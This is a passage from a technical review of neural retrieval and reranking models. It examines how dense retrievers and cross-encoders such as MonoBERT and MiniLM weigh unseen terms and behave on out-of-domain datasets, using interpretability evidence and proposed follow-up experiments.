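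Formal and colleagues counted a term as unseen if it occurred in fewer than 10 of the more than 500,000 training queries. The 97 queries from TREC 2019 and 2020 contain 42 such terms. Among terms with high weights, ΔRSJ differed significantly between seen and unseen terms for every model except BM25. Formal and colleagues concluded that lexical matching does not fully carry over to new terms. The unseen terms could still have appeared in pretraining data or training passages, since the definition covers only training queries.

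Next, they tested the retrievers on the biomedical collection TREC-COVID and on FiQA, which contains financial questions. The averages over all query terms were as follows.

| Retriever | ΔRSJ, TREC 2019–2020 | ΔRSJ, new collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dual encoder | −0.26 | −0.38 |
| TAS-B (dual encoder) | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| ColBERT (late interaction) | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| SPLADE (learned word weights) | 0.03 | 0.30 |

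The averages moved in opposite directions, so the retrievers did not all match fewer words in the new collections. BM25 overestimated the query terms there much more than any neural retriever did, with a ΔRSJ of 0.83. But the neural retrievers' errors also varied more from term to term, with their standard deviation relative to BM25 rising from about 0.8 to about 1.1.

The neural retrievers underestimated terms that were at least five times as common in the new collection as in MS MARCO. Formal and colleagues suggest that the retrievers had learned term importance specific to their training data. But if they had simply kept MS MARCO's IDF values, they should have overestimated these terms, because a word that is rare in MS MARCO and common in a medical collection has a higher IDF in MS MARCO. The underestimation looks more like a problem with unfamiliar words, which the retrievers may represent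 too poorly to match.

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, also reports that dense encoders often place new terms near unrelated concepts, and that dense models consistently do worse than BM25 on data unlike their training data. The claim about BM25 no longer holds in general. Nomic, one of the dual encoders that Clavié and colleagues tested, clearly outperformed BM25 on BEIR. However, newer retrievers train on much broader data, so BEIR differs less from what they were trained on.

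Even retrievers from 2022 could handle rare words well enough to rank well in a familiar collection. *Are We There Yet?* (Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues, 2022) compared dense with term-based retrieval on web search, with separate tests for queries with rare words, results that share few words with the query, and queries unlike those in training. The best dense retrievers passed nearly all the tests, where passing meant not ranking significantly worse than term-based retrieval on a group of queries. A retriever can pass by finding relevant documents through their meaning, so it may still underestimate a rare word by Formal and colleagues' measure.

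Neither study covers rerankers in much detail. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) cites substantial evidence that rerankers such as monoBERT stay effective outside their training domain, where dense retrievers have difficulty.

### Neuron integrated gradients

To see what changes inside a reranker, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024), in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, looked for the neurons that matter most on each dataset. They applied neuron integrated gradients to MonoBERT-large. Like integrated gradients, the method follows a straight path from an uninformative input to the real one. Neuron $y$ has activation $\gamma_y(t)$ at point $t$ on this path, and its importance for the output $F$ is

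$$\text{NIG}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma_y}\,\frac{\partial \gamma_y}{\partial t}\,dt$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to the neuron, and the second is how fast the neuron's activation changes. A neuron counts as important only if both are large at the same point on the path. If two neurons have activations $t$ and $t^2$, and the output is the first activation plus twice the second, their importances are 1 and 2, which add up to the total change in the output, 3.

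Vast and colleagues created the uninformative input by replacing all tokens with padding. This reduced the average gap between the probabilities of "relevant" and "non-relevant" from 1 to 0.21, so this input is only roughly neutral. They added up each neuron's importance over all tokens and averaged the totals over many query-passage pairs, using the 2019 TREC queries and seven datasets from other domains.

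Some neurons were important on every dataset. Important neurons also overlapped more between pairs of out-of-domain datasets than between those datasets and MS MARCO, but this was clear only after Vast and colleagues left out NFCorpus and Robust04. They conclude that MonoBERT has a separate set of neurons for out-of-domain data.

Their own ablation gives this conclusion little support. They set groups of neurons to zero and measured how much NDCG@10 fell on MS MARCO and on LoTTE, a benchmark that covers topics such as science, writing and recreation. Each group comes from the top 1% of neurons on the datasets named.

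| Neurons set to zero | Loss on MS MARCO (%) | Loss on LoTTE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Important for non-relevant passages on MS MARCO | 52.1 | 48.4 |
| Important for relevant passages on MS MARCO | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Important for non-relevant passages on all the other datasets | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Important for relevant passages on all the other datasets | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| Random neurons in the same layers | −0.1 | −0.9 |

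Removing the neurons chosen on MS MARCO hurts performance almost as much on LoTTE as on MS MARCO. Removing the neurons shared by the other datasets hurts slightly more on MS MARCO than on LoTTE, whereas it should hurt LoTTE more if those neurons were used only for new domains. The losses in the third and fourth rows are small partly because these groups contain only the neurons that the datasets have in common, fewer than 1% of neurons.

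### Important neurons and heads in three cross-encoders

Vast and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to MiniLM, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large. They used the TREC queries from 2019 to 2022 as in-domain data, along with six other datasets covering finance, biomedicine, general questions and news: FiQA, TREC-COVID, NFCorpus, BioASQ, Natural Questions and Robust04. This time they scored attention heads and the neurons inside the feed-forward networks. They paired each query with a relevant and a non-relevant passage, so a component counts as important if it helps to separate the two.

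Two groups of components were compared for each model: those with the highest average importance over the six new datasets, and those in the top 1% on all six. In MiniLM, the two groups are similar in size in each layer, so largely the same components matter on every new dataset. In both MonoBERT models, almost no component is in the top 1% on all six.

The same contrast appears in how information moves between the query, the passage and the special tokens. Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM's mechanism is more consistent because the model was pretrained to imitate the attention patterns of a larger one. They also suspect that MonoBERT has more parameters than it needs and has learned several ways of doing the same thing.

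The near-empty intersection overstates how much MonoBERT changes between datasets. If each important component had an independent 80% chance of being in the top 1% on any one dataset, 26% would be there on all six. At 50%, fewer than 2% would. If a model spreads its computation over many components of similar importance, many will also be near the cutoff, and small differences will decide which ones make the top 1%. The result is good evidence that MiniLM relies on a stable set of components, but weaker evidence that MonoBERT computes relevance differently in each domain.

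Vast and colleagues again report components specific to new domains, mostly attention heads in the later layers of MonoBERT-large. They identified them by comparing the components shared by the six new datasets with those shared by all the datasets, including TREC. But adding any dataset can only remove components from the shared set. To show that the TREC data are special, one would have to compare the components lost by adding TREC with those lost by adding, say, another biomedical dataset.

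Other evidence suggests a common process across datasets. The masks that switch off most of the routes between parts of the input also preserve ranking quality on the six new datasets, where NDCG@10 falls by at most 0.03. Vast and colleagues report that their later cross-encoder, which keeps only the most important routes, is faster and ranks better out of domain.

One experiment gave different results on the new datasets. When Vast and colleagues blocked all attention within and between the query and the passage, the MonoBERT models fell to chance on the TREC queries but stayed above chance elsewhere. They infer that these models can still match query and passage, presumably in the [CLS] token. Alternatively, some property of the passage alone, such as its length, may help predict relevance on the new datasets.

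### Matching heads and the separation of relevant passages

In all three models, the attention heads that match query and passage words in the TREC data are also distinctive on the new datasets. In the two smaller models, the most distinctive of these heads perform especially well on hard negatives in those datasets.

What happens after the matching changes more. Vast and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to test how well each layer separates relevant from non-relevant passages. For two groups of vectors with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and a common covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the method finds the direction $w$ that maximises

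$$\frac{\left(w^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)\right)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

The groups are far apart along this direction compared with the spread within each group. The researchers then classified the passages by their position on it, separately for the vectors of [CLS], the first six query tokens and the average passage token.

The classification was less accurate on the new datasets than on the TREC data, and accuracy began to rise only in later layers. Using hard negatives instead of random passages had the same two effects. Vast and colleagues infer that cross-encoders rely more on exact word matches outside their training domain, which makes it easier for hard negatives to mislead them.

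That inference goes beyond the evidence. A model that relied more on exact matches should still reject random passages easily, since they share few words with the query, but the drop in accuracy was general. The attention heads for exact matches also behaved much the same on old and new data, with no reported increase in their activity. A simpler explanation is that the models detect matching words equally well on both but handle unfamiliar subject matter less well. Differences in the relevance labels could also contribute, because assessors labelled the TREC passages more thoroughly than those in most other datasets.

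A direct test would be to disable the exact-matching heads on each dataset and compare the relative drop in NDCG. If cross-encoders rely more on exact matches in new domains, the drop should be larger there.

The discriminant analysis is like a refitted probe because it finds the best direction in the new data. The ranker's scoring layer applies weights learned on MS MARCO to the final [CLS] vector of any passage, so it is like a probe transferred without refitting. If the best direction separated the new passages much better than the ranker's score did, the relevance information would be present in a form the scoring layer cannot use.

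### Recognising a match and weighing it

Formal and colleagues conclude that neural retrievers match words less reliably in new domains, whereas Vast and colleagues infer that cross-encoders depend more on word matches there. The difference in architecture can explain much of this contrast. When "legionella" appears in both the query and the passage, a cross-encoder starts with the same embeddings for both copies, and a matching head can connect them even if the model has learned nothing about the bacterium. In MiniLM, the matching heads work mostly on these embeddings. A dual encoder has to preserve the word through two separate encodings and may lose it if it represents the word poorly.

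How much a match should count depends partly on how rare the term is, and the rarity information in a cross-encoder's weights may not suit a new collection. Lu and colleagues refitted their regressions to reconstruct MiniLM's scores on BEIR, so their results do not show whether the model combines matches and rarity there as it does on MS MARCO. Applying the MS MARCO regression unchanged would test that.

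Chowdhury and colleagues connect their results to Formal and colleagues' findings, and take the differences in RankLlama2-13b as evidence that the ranker cannot match terms it has not seen before. But they did not separate familiar from unfamiliar terms, and the features that disappeared are length and word totals. Coverage, which depends directly on recognising matches, shows no such loss in the three rankers they describe as stable. Their experiment is better evidence for LLM rerankers still recognising matching words in new domains than against it.

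### Misspelled and reworded queries

None of these experiments changes only the wording of a query. Chowdhury and colleagues and Vast and colleagues compare whole datasets, so their results do not show what happens inside a ranker when someone misspells a word or rephrases a question. The closest evidence on activations comes from Savolainen and colleagues' translated passages, where the effect of an added word still reached TAS-B's [CLS] token but no individual attention head stood out.

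A misspelling would make a useful test because it changes the classical features but hardly changes what the user wants. For the query "herron bird nest" and the original heron passage, exact coverage falls from 2 to 1. A coverage probe trained on correctly spelled queries could then be applied to this query. If it predicts about 1, the ranker encodes exact spelling matches. A prediction of about 2 would mean that the ranker has connected "herron" with "heron" and that its coverage feature is closer to a count of matching meanings.

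Rewording the query "heron bird nest" as "where do herons breed" removes the exact matches for "bird" and "nest" but keeps most of the meaning. Recording the activity of the matching attention heads for both versions would show whether heads that match different words with related meanings take over when heads that match identical words lose those matches.
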